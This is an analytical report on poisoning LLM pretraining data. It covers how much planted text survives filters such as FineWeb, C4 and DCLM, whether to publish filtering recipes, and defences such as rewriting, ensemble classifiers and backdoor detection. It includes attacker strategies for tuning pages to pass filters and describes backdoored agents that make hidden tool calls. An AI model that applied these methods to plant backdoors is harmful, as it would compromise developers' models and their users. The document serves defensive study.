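The table shows enrichment ratios calculated from the survival rates that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured. It compares three kinds of text from anti-crawler tools with all the raw pages in the study's Common Crawl sample, and with only the pages that passed the recipe's language check.

| Text | FineWeb, against all pages | FineWeb, against English pages | C4, against all pages | C4, against English pages |
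|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Nepenthes, trained on web pages | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Blogger's trap, archived pages | 7.9 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.4 |

Poison Fountain's text makes up a larger share of the filtered data than of the whole crawl only because it is in English. Among English pages, its share falls by more than half under FineWeb and stays about the same under C4.

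If only English pages can survive, dividing each recipe's overall survival rate by 28.1%, the English share of the raw pages, gives a rougher estimate of the rate for English pages. The ratios are then 0.4 for FineWeb and 0.9 for C4, nearly the same as those from the measured rates, which are more reliable. C4's ratio is close to 1 by either method.

The ratio against all pages describes how the poison share changes between crawl and corpus. The ratio against English pages is more useful for judging heavy filtering, because someone building an English model would remove the other languages anyway. By that measure, the rules after the language check gave Poison Fountain little or no advantage.

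The blogger's trap is an exception. Its pages were nonsense with tidy paragraphs, and FineWeb kept them about twice as often as ordinary English pages. The sample had only 55 pages, all from one site, so the exact ratio isn't reliable. But the result shows that a recipe can increase the share of bad text, even among English pages, if the text has the format its rules select for.

DCLM's recipe filters most heavily, so its ratio would be the most interesting, but the counts are too small to make it reliable. Only one Poison Fountain document survived the full recipe, and one more would have doubled the ratio.

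DCLM's classifier alone had a ratio of 3.8 against English pages, but that figure doesn't apply to the whole recipe. Ratios for successive steps can be multiplied only if each one describes the documents that reach that step.

Other types of poison also show little enrichment. Graf and colleagues' planted comments had an enrichment ratio of about 0.8 relative to natural comments under the Dolma 3 filters, and Poison Fountain's code had a ratio of 0.99 relative to raw GitHub files under the StarCoder2 recipe.

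None of this text was written using the filters' results, apart from some of Graf and colleagues' comments in a separate experiment. An attacker who owned whole pages and tuned them until they all passed could reach the maximum of 1/*c*. Measured against English pages, that maximum is about 3 for FineWeb and 2 for C4. Mohri and colleagues' figures imply about 13 for DCLM, or 48 measured against the whole crawl. Tuning could therefore raise the poison share most under DCLM, which is also the recipe with the least evidence about the effect of tuned text.

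### Do large models need such heavy filtering?

Mohri and colleagues questioned whether developers with enough computing should filter at all. They began by measuring how much text DCLM's filters keep:

| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Limits on repeated text within a page | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| All the rule-based filters | 13% |
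| Full recipe, with deduplication and the quality classifier | 2.1% |

The first three figures come from running each filter alone on the raw text. If those filters worked independently, they would together keep 6.4%. The full set of rules keeps twice that, so the filters must often remove the same pages. Deduplication and the classifier then keep about a sixth of what the rules leave.

For the main comparison, the researchers took 670 million tokens of raw crawl and made five versions, one for each row of the table. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the raw text and on each filtered version, for many lengths of time. They then measured how well each model predicted text from three cleaner collections.

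With little training, models did better on the filtered versions. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text, but the smallest model never did. The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from bad text without disturbing what it learns from good text. They also checked whether DCLM's version did worse only because it contained so little text, 2.1% of the sample. The unfiltered text still did better when they gave that version 100 million tokens.

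Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important whenever computing is limited. The larger the raw pool, the longer a model has to train before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. The researchers estimate that training on the full 240-trillion-token pool would become better than training on the version with only rule-based filtering at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give for the largest pretraining runs, based on a 2025 source. The estimate extrapolates from results on at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large.

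### What poison would do to an unfiltered model

Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the raw text, both strings of made-up words and real pages with their words shuffled. The made-up words did less harm as the models grew. The shuffled pages helped a 330-million-parameter model once it had trained for long enough, even when they outnumbered the normal text, probably because words that belong together still appeared on the same page. The output of a crawler trap like Nepenthes is more coherent than shuffled pages, so it may also do little harm to a large model.

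They expect false statements to be different. A model that trains on enough sentences giving the wrong capital of France should learn the wrong capital, although they didn't test this. They used a language model to check crawl pages related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, and found that pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. That is reassuring about honest mistakes, but it is weak evidence about a subject that an attacker has chosen.

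Their simplified theory shows how filtering would affect such a subject. Suppose the model's answer depends on the relevant pages in its training data, and a share *A* of them give the right answer. If wrong pages survive filtering *r* times as often as right ones, the share giving the right answer becomes

*A*′ = *A* / (*A* + (1 − *A*) × *r*)

Filtering helps when *r* is below 1 and does harm when it is above 1. Here *r* is the enrichment ratio for pages on one subject rather than for the whole crawl, and it could be high for an obscure subject even if it is low overall. Suppose there are 18 honest pages about two little-known printer companies and 2 planted ones. If a heavy filter keeps both planted pages but only 2 of the honest ones, *r* is 9, and the share of pages with the right answer falls from 90% to 50%. Mohri and colleagues also note that a very strict filter may remove nearly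 all the pages that support the right answer.

Looser filtering would therefore reduce the model's exposure to some kinds of poison and increase its exposure to others. If the developer in the worked example used only DCLM's rules, which keep 13% of the pool, poison that passes every filter would produce about 83 encounters in 260 billion tokens instead of 516, because more clean text would share those tokens. But poison that only the classifier can catch, such as the blogger's trap pages, would go from no encounters to 83.

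A developer with enough computing power could instead train on the whole unfiltered pool. One of Mohri and colleagues' estimates assumes four passes over the pool. A model would then see each of the 10,000 poisoned documents four times, for 40,000 exposures in total, even though they would make up only about one document in 20 million.

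## Does publishing a recipe help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a recipe probably helps defenders more than attackers when the poison is ordinary prose, because such text often passes filters the attacker has never seen. It may help attackers more when the poison is strange-looking text that would not get past the filter without tuning. Nobody has tested either claim on a company's private filter, so the answer is partly a matter of judgement.

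### Why keep a filter secret?

Attackers cannot test drafts in private against a secret filter. Graf and colleagues warn that the developers of DCLM, FineWeb and Olmo are easier to target because they disclose their sources as well as their filters, but leave open how much this helps attackers.

For an attacker who controls whole pages, the share of pages that survive filtering gives a rough upper limit on how much knowing the recipe helps. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that about a third of English pages pass FineWeb's filters. An attacker who knows nothing about the filters and whose pages are no better written than average would therefore need about 750 pages to get 250 into the corpus, while a white-box attacker, who knows the filters, might need only 250. About one English page in 13 survives DCLM's recipe, so the uninformed attacker would need about 3,250.

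By this estimate, an attacker who can't see the recipe has to write 3 to 13 times as many pages. A language model can easily write the extra pages, though hosting them and getting them crawled takes more work. A careful attacker's pages would also pass the filter more often than the average page, so secrecy would help defenders less than the estimate suggests.

Keeping the filter secret helps much more against poison that looks broken, such as the computer-generated fragments in *Winter Soldier*. Suppose one in 10,000 untuned drafts of this kind passes the filter. An attacker without the filter would need 2.5 million pages to get 250 into the corpus. An attacker with the filter could reword pages until they passed, so a few hundred might be enough if the poison still worked after the rewording.

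When many developers share a filter, an attacker can use the results of one round of testing against all of them. Developers do reuse recipes, but often with changes. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* processed a Common Crawl archive with FineWeb's software and similar steps, which left about 200 billion tokens. It skipped quality filtering to keep the text diverse, so pages tuned to score well on a quality classifier would have had no advantage. Recipes can also differ greatly, as the survival rates for Poison Fountain's text showed.

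Other developers reuse the finished data. *EngGPT2* (2026), which presents a language model of that name, took German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus. FineWeb-2's pages date from 2013 to April 2024, so nothing an attacker posts now can reach a model through it. A shared corpus spreads any poison it already contains, but one person who finds a planted page can warn everyone who uses the data.

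A developer can't withdraw a classifier that people have already downloaded, but can replace it fairly cheaply. Scoring all of FineWeb with a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's would cost about $12,000 at $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for Olmo 3. They estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost $2.75 million. The developer would also have to check that the new filter produces an equally good model, which can cost more than the scoring.

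Secrecy also protects less if public filters work as surrogates for the private one, which outsiders can't check.

### What outsiders can do with an open recipe

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could measure how much poison survives and find a planted page in FineWeb only because the crawl, the recipes and the corpus were public. They relied on Common Crawl because commercial crawlers, including those of AI companies, don't disclose what they fetch or store. If the same page had entered a company's private training data, no outsider could have found it there.

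People who discuss these tools disagree about whether the output passes training-data filters. The researchers found 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about the output. In 11 threads, people said it passes, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. The measurements partly support both groups, since most of Poison Fountain's code passes and whether its text passes depends on the recipe.

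Such results are useful to both sides. They show developers that their filters accept well-formatted nonsense, but owners of crawler traps can use the same results to get more text past the filters, for example by ending paragraphs with full stops. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, so at least one operator could act on such findings quickly.

An open corpus is most useful to an investigator who already has a lead, such as a suspicious site or an odd answer from a model, because open data doesn't make planted text easy to find. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 443 million FineWeb documents, they already knew which site to look for. Searching for known phrases wouldn't have found Poison Fountain's text, which changes constantly, and a careful attacker would not announce an address on Reddit.

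Souly and colleagues weighed a similar question before publishing their finding about 250 documents. In their ethics statement, they argue that disclosure helps defenders more because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. They were releasing a research result rather than a filter, and they withheld the code and data that might have helped attackers.

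Souly and colleagues' argument applies to a recipe only if the developer does something the attacker couldn't foresee. If a developer runs a published recipe unchanged on a new crawl, the attacker can know in advance how the data will be filtered. The developer can still inspect the data and the model afterwards, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this requires defences that work on very large datasets.

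Developers mostly give research reasons for publishing their recipes. Penedo and colleagues were concerned about a growing gap between what companies and the public know about curation. While designing FineWeb, they trained more than 70 test models, which took about 80,000 hours on H100 chips, or $160,000 at Olmo's price of $2 per hour. Other groups can use the results without repeating the tests. Keeping FineWeb's recipe secret would have denied small developers this saving but made little difference to large companies with their own recipes.

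Ettinger and colleagues argue that releasing a strong model should mean releasing everything that went into it. They published the data and code behind Olmo 3 along with the models, so researchers can trace a model's reasoning back to its training data.

Hidden training data also makes some results hard to explain. Some models improve on a benchmark even when researchers train them with meaningless rewards, which can happen if the test questions were in the earlier training data. Researchers can check for this only if they can search that data. The same kind of search would help someone who suspects that poisoned data caused a model's strange behaviour.

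### Does a quality filter have a key?

Computer security has a well-known rule against relying on secret designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should have to stay secret.

Modern encryption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which means that only the key has to be secret. Anyone can read the design of AES, the most widely used cipher, but someone trying to guess a key faces at least 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and a nearly correct guess is no more useful than a random one.

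Developers can also keep details of a quality filter secret, but a rough guess at those details is often enough to get past it. An attacker who doesn't know the minimum score for keeping a document can aim well above any likely threshold. Most classifiers score clear explanations highly, so the attacker can write those without knowing a particular classifier's weights.

Changing what the developer keeps secret wouldn't solve this problem. In encryption, the intended readers of a message have the key, but a data filter has to pass good web pages written by people who don't have the filter and have probably never heard of it. An attacker who writes like those people will therefore get pages through about as often as they do, whatever the secret is.

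Random sampling is the closest thing a filtering recipe has to a cryptographic key, because nobody can predict the draw. If a developer keeps a random half of the pages, even a white-box attacker can't tell which ones will stay. But the draw removes honest and planted pages at the same rate, so it halves the number of planted pages without changing their share of the corpus. The developer also loses half the corpus, and the attacker can restore the original number of planted pages by posting twice as many.

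Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to depend on a secret filter, but it doesn't show that publishing one is harmless. Cryptographers publish a cipher so that others can try to break it, and they trust it if nobody succeeds. Researchers, however, have already got nonsense and faulty text past public quality filters. Publishing such a filter exposes weaknesses its developer may not be able to fix.

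### What search engines and spam filters keep private

Search engines also have to judge pages written to deceive them, and the companies that run them keep many of their methods secret. After ruling that Google had a search monopoly, a US court ordered the company to share information about the pages in its index with certain competitors, including each page's spam score and the times when Google first saw and last crawled it. Google appealed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit in which Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that "fighting spam depends on obscurity".

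Reid gives the example of spammers who buy or hack respectable websites and replace the content. If Google's scores leaked, spammers could pick sites that Google considers low-risk, and they would benefit if Google's assessment of the old content carried over to the new. The scores that DCLM's developers publish with their corpus would help a poisoner less, because DCLM's classifier scores each page's current text and doesn't use the site's history.

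The affidavit is weak evidence of how much secrecy helps, because Google wanted to avoid sharing the data. Reid also objected that sharing it would give competitors an unfair advantage. Notes available from the US Department of Justice on Google's ranking methods include the claim that someone could closely approximate Google without obtaining its ranking signals.

According to the same notes, Google avoids simply predicting which results people will click, partly because clicks are easy to manipulate. This precaution works even if spammers know about it, because it favours signals that are hard to fake. The classifiers in DCLM and FineWeb-Edu rely entirely on a page's text, which its author can change at will.

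A training filter is easier to keep secret than a search engine's ranking. Anyone can type a query and see which pages Google ranks highly, so spammers get some feedback whatever Google discloses. A private training filter gives outsiders no list of accepted pages, and an attacker may wait a year or more before there is a model to test.

A training filter's failures are harder to fix, however. Google can remove a spam page from its results after noticing it, but a developer who finds poisoned data after training may have to retrain the model from scratch, as Graf and colleagues point out. That makes outside checks before training more valuable.

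SpamAssassin, an open-source e-mail filter, has public rules, but each mail server can also train it on its own users' messages. A spammer can test a draft against the public rules, but not against a particular server's trained filter. AI developers could similarly publish their filtering rules and train a classifier on private examples.

### Releasing some parts of a recipe

The parts of a recipe differ in what they offer each side:

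| Part | What an attacker gains | What an auditor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | A rough idea of what passes | Knowledge of which problems the filter doesn't check for |
| Code and limits for the rules | An exact test of a page's format | A way to measure how often poison passes the rules |
| Classifier weights | An exact score for every draft | A way to find text that the classifier overrates |
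| Keep threshold | Knowledge of when to stop editing | A way to turn scores into survival rates |
| Classifier's training examples | A style to imitate, and material for a copy of the classifier | A way to look for bias, or for poison in the examples |
| Final data | Examples of sites and pages that passed | A way to search for planted pages |

Withholding one part of a recipe often does little to stop attackers if the other parts are public. An attacker with the training examples and a description of the method can train a similar classifier. One with the rules and the weights can score a sample of Common Crawl and estimate the minimum score for the top tenth.

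The exact threshold matters most to an attacker who pads a weak page with better text. In the earlier example, a 1,000-word page needed 282 extra words to pass. An attacker who didn't know the threshold and aimed for a score of 0.5 would need to add about 4,000 words. Hiding the threshold would also inconvenience auditors, who would have to estimate it before calculating a survival rate.

The final data probably favours defenders most, because auditors can search it for poison, while attackers can only learn from it which sites to target next. The classifier's weights are harder to judge because they let anyone measure its mistakes, but they are also what an attacker needs most if their poison looks like broken text. A developer could share the weights only with selected auditors, or let those auditors submit a limited number of texts for scoring, but fewer people would then look for weaknesses.

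Researchers who study poisoning already release their work selectively. Graf and colleagues published their code for estimating survival. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues published survival rates but no deployable poison.

### Publishing later

A recipe published after a corpus's last crawl can't help anyone poison that corpus. Olmo 3's web crawls ran until the end of 2024, and its developers published the recipe in 2025. However, its rules closely follow DCLM's, which had been public since June 2024. Someone who read DCLM's recipe when it came out had about six months to post pages that would pass similar rules before Olmo 3's crawls ended. They couldn't have tested those pages on Olmo 3's quality classifier, because its developers hadn't released it yet.

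Delaying a recipe's publication protects a later corpus only if its developer changes the filter. It also delays outside audits. If auditors first see the recipe after training, their findings can improve the next model, but removing poison from the current one may mean training it again. A developer could have some of this auditing done before training by giving a few auditors early access.

### What the EU requires companies to disclose

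The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls for a general description of how a company removes illegal content, but not for details of quality filters, and it excludes data selection that aims to make the model more capable. The Commission's stated reason for protecting curation details is commercial confidentiality, not the risk of poisoning.

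The summary can still reveal which filter a company used. For each type of data, such as text, a company has to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used. A company that trained mainly on FineWeb-Edu would have to name it, which would reveal the filter that selected its text. But a company that applied its own filter to Common Crawl could name Common Crawl and describe in general terms how it selected the text.

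Companies with their own crawlers have to disclose more about where their text came from. They must name the crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected. Smaller companies must list the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

This list shows which sites supply a lot of text. It could be more useful than the filter to someone who plants comments, because rewording a comment barely changes its chance of surviving the filter. Auditors can use the same list to decide where to look for planted text.

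The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

Regulators can ask for more information than the public gets. Annex XI of the Act (in *AI Act Documents*) requires technical documentation of curation methods, including cleaning and filtering, which the AI Office can request. Annex XII (available from the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires companies to describe these methods to businesses that build products on the model. Many open-source models are exempt from both requirements, though not from the public summary. Neither annex mentions handing over a working filter, and without one a regulator couldn't measure how much poisoned data gets through.

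## Which defences still work when the attacker knows the recipe?

Defences that change the text or restrict what a finished model can do work better against an attacker who knows the recipe than defences that filter pages by how they look. Removing readers' comments, rewriting pages before training and limiting what agents can do don't depend on secrecy, though each stops only some attacks. No published study seems to have tested a private classifier, a random threshold or a set of dissimilar classifiers against poisoned text written to pass a pretraining recipe's filters.

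### How much poison would a filter have to remove?

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If an attacker gets 10,000 such documents into a crawl, a filter that removes 97.5% of them leaves 250, so it has to remove more than 97.5% to stop the attack. The fraction of the poison that a filter removes is its recall. If the attack needs *k* documents and the attacker plants *N*, the filter needs

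recall > 1 − *k*/*N*

For 1,000 planted documents that is 75%, and for 100,000 it is 99.75%. The same formula gives the attacker's workload. Against a filter with recall *R*, the attacker has to plant *k*/(1 − *R*) documents, so 90% recall makes the attack ten times as much work and 99% makes it a hundred times as much. (These figures assume that the developer trains on the whole corpus once.)

Developers judge a quality filter by how well a model learns from the text it keeps. They don't design it to catch poisoned pages, and it can do well by their measure while letting through one bad page in ten. DCLM's recipe keeps about 2% of a crawl, so if the 10,000 poisoned pages were no better than average, about 210 would get through. That is just under 250, but only because the recipe discards nearly everything, and an attacker can write better pages than average. Filtering less would dilute some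 poisons but let others through.

Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, because attacks need so little of it. They add that poison written as ordinary prose has few features that a filter could recognise.

False alarms are a smaller problem here than in most security work, because the developer can delete flagged pages without checking them. DCLM-Baseline has about three billion documents. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag 30 million clean pages, or 3,000 for each of the 10,000 poisoned ones. That is far too many for people to check, but deleting them all would remove only 1% of the corpus. Such a detector would still be useful if it caught enough of the poisoned pages.

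### Adding something secret or random to the filter

A developer could publish most of a recipe and add a private classifier. Running one over a large corpus takes fairly little compute, but it helps only while it stays secret. It also has to reject text that the public classifiers accept. It probably wouldn't if it shared their design, since rewording pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the scores from all three of the similar classifiers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested.

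A stricter threshold helps somewhat. Raising FineWeb-Edu's threshold from 3 to 4 cut the share of reworded pages that got in from 6% to about 1%, but stricter thresholds also made models worse at everyday common sense.

Random thresholds are an old idea. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) traces them to a proposal from 2006, and also describes systems that choose a classifier at random from a collection. OpenAI's recipe for GPT-3 used something similar, although its purpose was variety and not security. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a classifier gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the recipe kept the page if a random number was larger than 1 − *s*. With the researchers' settings, the chance of keeping a page was

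P(kept) = 1 / (2 − *s*)⁹

The recipe kept every page that scored 1, 42% of those that scored 0.9, 2.6% of those that scored 0.5, and 0.2% of those that scored 0. A rule like this hurts an attacker who stops editing as soon as a draft barely passes, but it does little against one who aims for the highest possible score. The developer also loses some good pages.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) gives a theoretical argument for randomness. In its model, the defender does best by choosing at random among thresholds on how much the attacker stands to gain. This suits a bank, which can estimate what a fraudulent payment is worth, but a developer can't easily tell what a page about apple trees is worth to a poisoner. The attacker in the model does best by imitating normal behaviour, which a poisoner can do by writing ordinary prose.

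The closest experimental evidence comes from e-mail. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) compared a single spam classifier with a system that switched at random between two classifiers using different features:

| Filter | Accuracy on ordinary mail | Accuracy on mail altered to fool it |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Random choice of two | 96.2% | 86.8% |

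Random switching helped a lot and had little downside, but a developer filtering a crawl can do better by running both classifiers on every page. If 10,000 poisoned pages all pass one classifier and fail the other, choosing a classifier at random for each page would let about 5,000 through, while requiring both to approve would let none through.

Randomness may not stop an attacker from copying a private classifier either. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) reviews a proposal to add noise to a classifier's weights. It argues that the noisy versions must remain accurate to be useful, so an attacker can still use their outputs to build a good copy. According to the review, watching for suspicious patterns of queries is more promising, and it worked well in a test on images of handwritten digits. That might protect a private classifier that selected auditors can query,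 but not one that anyone can download.

### Requiring unlike classifiers to agree

Two classifiers that each remove 90% of the poisoned documents together leave 1% of them if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same documents. Combining classifiers therefore works best when they make different mistakes.

NVIDIA's corpus Nemotron-CC already combines three classifiers, but in a way that makes an attack easier. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ranked the pages with each classifier, divided each ranking into 20 groups and gave every page the best of its three group placements. A poisoned page therefore has to do well on only one classifier, and all three are public.

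NVIDIA's recipe also exempts high-scoring pages from the rule-based filters, because those filters had removed 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, a single such rule removed nearly all of the Poison Fountain text that was filtered out, and DCLM's classifier would have accepted much of it. They didn't test NVIDIA's recipe, but its exemption could let in more of this text.

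If the recipe instead used each page's lowest score from the three classifiers, an attacker would have to satisfy all three, but the developer might lose a lot of good text. Su and colleagues compared the 1,000 sites that supplied the most high-scoring pages under FineWeb-Edu's classifier with the top 1,000 under DCLM's, and found only 368 sites on both lists.

The closest thing to a test on bad text is Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' comparison of recipes. They rebuilt a blogger's crawler trap in six page formats, and no format did well under both FineWeb and DCLM. Keeping only pages that passed both recipes would have removed at least 99.7% of the nonsense in every format, compared with 97.5% in the example above. But only 1.2% of real pages from FineWeb passed the DCLM reproduction, so this would also have discarded nearly all the good text. The researchers also didn't try to write pages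 that would pass both recipes, and a well-written false article might do so without any tuning.

Other comparisons, which didn't test poisoned data, show that classifiers overlook different things. In *Gaperon*, four classifiers ranked the same hidden exam questions differently. *propella-1* (2026) took 10,000 pages from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality levels and scored several properties of each page separately. Even the top level had pages with commercial bias or little information. A separate score for commercial bias might catch some planted brand preferences.

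### Checking where the text came from

Graf and colleagues suggest several checks on a text's origin but didn't test them. One is for the extraction program to recognise readers' comments and either remove them or filter them separately from the article. This should be feasible, since 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress. If a better program kept only 1% of planted comments, rather than 71.9%, an attacker would need to post about 470,000 comments instead of 6,500 to get 250 into the corpus.

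Removing comments still works when the attacker knows about it, unless they can disguise a comment as part of the article. The attacker could still publish articles on their own site. Removing comments would also lose the developer useful discussions, such as readers' corrections to a wrong article.

Su and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments from people without accounts. By their count, this would affect less than 1% of the crawl they examined. An attacker could respond by creating accounts. Extending the rule to every site where anyone can register and publish would reduce the weight of much more of the selected data, since DCLM's classifier selected more pages from WordPress's hosting site and Stack Exchange than from anywhere else in that crawl.

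Graf and colleagues also propose comparing successive crawls of a page and treating it as riskier if new comments have appeared. This would flag many honest comments, and it wouldn't work on pages crawled only once. Olmo 3's recipe does nearly the opposite, since it keeps the latest version of any near-copies.

A site's other pages offer some evidence about the quality of a new page. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored three million pages from 532,628 sites with ten classifiers. Roughly half of the variation in scores was between sites rather than within them. Three pages from a site predicted the quality of the rest moderately well, with a correlation of 0.53. But a poisoner can keep their own site consistently well written, or post a comment on a good site and benefit from that site's reputation.

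Links between sites were a poor guide to quality. Crawling the best-connected sites first found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many good pages as crawling in a random order, depending on the classifier. Links may still work as a defence, because a site can be poorly written without being deceptive. Ostendorff cites a 2007 study in which links helped to identify web spam. An attacker who knew that the filter used links would have to obtain them from other sites, which is harder than rewording a page.

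Blocklists cover very little of the web. *CRED-1* (2026) merged two open lists of unreliable sites into one of 2,672 domains, a number equal to less than 0.01% of the 34.3 million domains in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl. An attacker can also register a new domain that isn't on any list.

Lists of sites publicly identified as serving poison are more relevant. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend them because they work however well written the poison is. But two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which no Reddit post had mentioned, held 88.5% of the output the researchers found in Common Crawl. A blocklist based on Reddit posts would have caught only 11.5% of that output, and it would have missed any attacker who didn't publicise their sites.

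### Checking whether the content is right

The easiest check for code is whether the software interfaces it uses exist, but this doesn't separate Poison Fountain's code from real code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a nonexistent name in 3.4% of Poison Fountain's Python files that used the standard library, and in 3.8% of the real ones. They also looked up names in a table built from half of a large code corpus. This method wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half, because a real name missing from the table looks the same as an invented one.

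Most of the mistakes are in how the code behaves. Human annotators found broken logic in 57% of Poison Fountain's code documents and misuse of a real interface in 58%. Running the code could reveal some of these mistakes, but a tester has to know what the program should do, and many files run only as part of a larger project. The researchers recommend checking program behaviour and factual claims, but they didn't build a system to do it.

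The researchers tested whether language models could find the mistakes. Six models received the annotators' instructions and labelled up to 322 documents each. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if labels agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92 on a similar measure.

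GPT-5.4-mini flagged 64.6% of the documents as defective, close to the annotators' 68.0%, but its agreement with them on which documents were defective was limited (kappa 0.48). The models matched the annotators more closely on false facts and nonexistent interfaces, which a model could check without following the whole document. All the models underreported broken logic and misused interfaces.

The best of the six models agreed with the annotators on 80% of the documents and labelled 59.6% defective. These figures imply that it caught about 79% of the defective documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the sound ones. Against a filter with 79% recall, an attacker would need to plant about five times as much text. More capable models are now available and would probably do better, though the study doesn't show by how much.

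Careful checking is more affordable for the filtered text than for an entire crawl. Su and colleagues ran a 12-billion-parameter model over about 850 billion tokens of web text in 2024, so a similar pass to look for factual errors would be feasible. But it wouldn't catch every poisoned document, because a document can carry a backdoor without stating anything false.

Knowing how an attack works may not be enough to filter it out. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that operate on fine-tuning data and concluded that poisoning can survive such defences. In one setting, the defender knew the attack's exact method and target, which is more than a real developer would know.

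### Rewriting every page

Some developers use language models to improve the writing on web pages, and the rewriting can also damage any poison in the pages. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed the quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page one paragraph at a time. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned pages would have to reach the rewriting step for 250 to survive it, calculated from these results.

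| Poison | What had to survive | Survived rewriting | Pages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% | 20,800 |
| Repeating earlier instructions | Repeated text | 1.0% | 25,000 |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% | 3,700 |
| One company or product is better than another | Claim | 65.3% | 380 |

Rewriting is the only defence here with a measured recall above 97.5% on poison known to work in pretraining. The poison survived in three of 257 documents (1.2%), but the sample is too small to rule out a true survival rate above 2.5%. The harmful answers themselves survived 70% of the time, but without their trigger they wouldn't create a backdoor.

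An attacker who knows that a developer rewrites pages gains little by refining gibberish, but can switch to hiding poison in the content that a paraphrase is meant to preserve. Hu and colleagues planted an agent backdoor using ordinary prose, and it worked best with an ordinary trigger. A faithful paraphrase might keep both the prose's meaning and the trigger, though neither group tested this.

Rewriting protects a model only if the developer discards the original pages. Su and colleagues kept them and added 1.9 trillion tokens of new text. They also produced five kinds of text from high-scoring pages, including encyclopaedic prose, questions with answers and lists of facts. If a planted claim survived each kind of rewriting at the 65% rate, one poisoned page would produce about three more documents containing it.

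Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages raises the scores of some bad ones, so it is safer to filter before rewriting. Rewriting also introduces mistakes.

### Looking for a backdoor after training

Training on clean data weakens some poisons, but it strengthened Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor. The usual benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

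*SilentCall* tested several ways to find a hidden tool call in a finished model. Four benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy didn't reliably separate poisoned models from clean ones, because the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger. Sampling at high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, worked better. At the highest temperature, the poisoned models made the hidden call in 2% to 4% of tests without the trigger. A clean model never made it in 12,000 tests.

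The tester needs to recognise the harmful action but doesn't need to know the trigger. The researchers knew the exact call to look for, whereas a developer would need a general detector. The researchers also found that an attacker who controls the later training can make the call appear less often in this test. An attacker who only posts poison on the web can't do this.

Another method compares the model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. The largest shift from the starting model was 1.5 to 2.2 times as great in the poisoned models as in the clean ones. This is practical for fine-tuning, but for pretraining the developer would have to train a second model from scratch on data known to be clean.

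If a developer finds a backdoor, tracing it to its source may help to remove it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) proposes searching fine-tuning data for examples with an unusually strong influence on the model, then training the model to undo their effect. Estimating the influence of billions of web pages would take far more computation, and the developer would first have to know which behaviour to trace.

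### Limiting what an agent can do

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control a deployed agent's actions than to clean its training data. An operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions its task requires, and ask a person to approve risky actions. These controls don't depend on secrecy or on knowing the trigger. An agent with no network access can't send a user's password to an attacker, whatever its training data contained, but it also can't do legitimate tasks that need the network.

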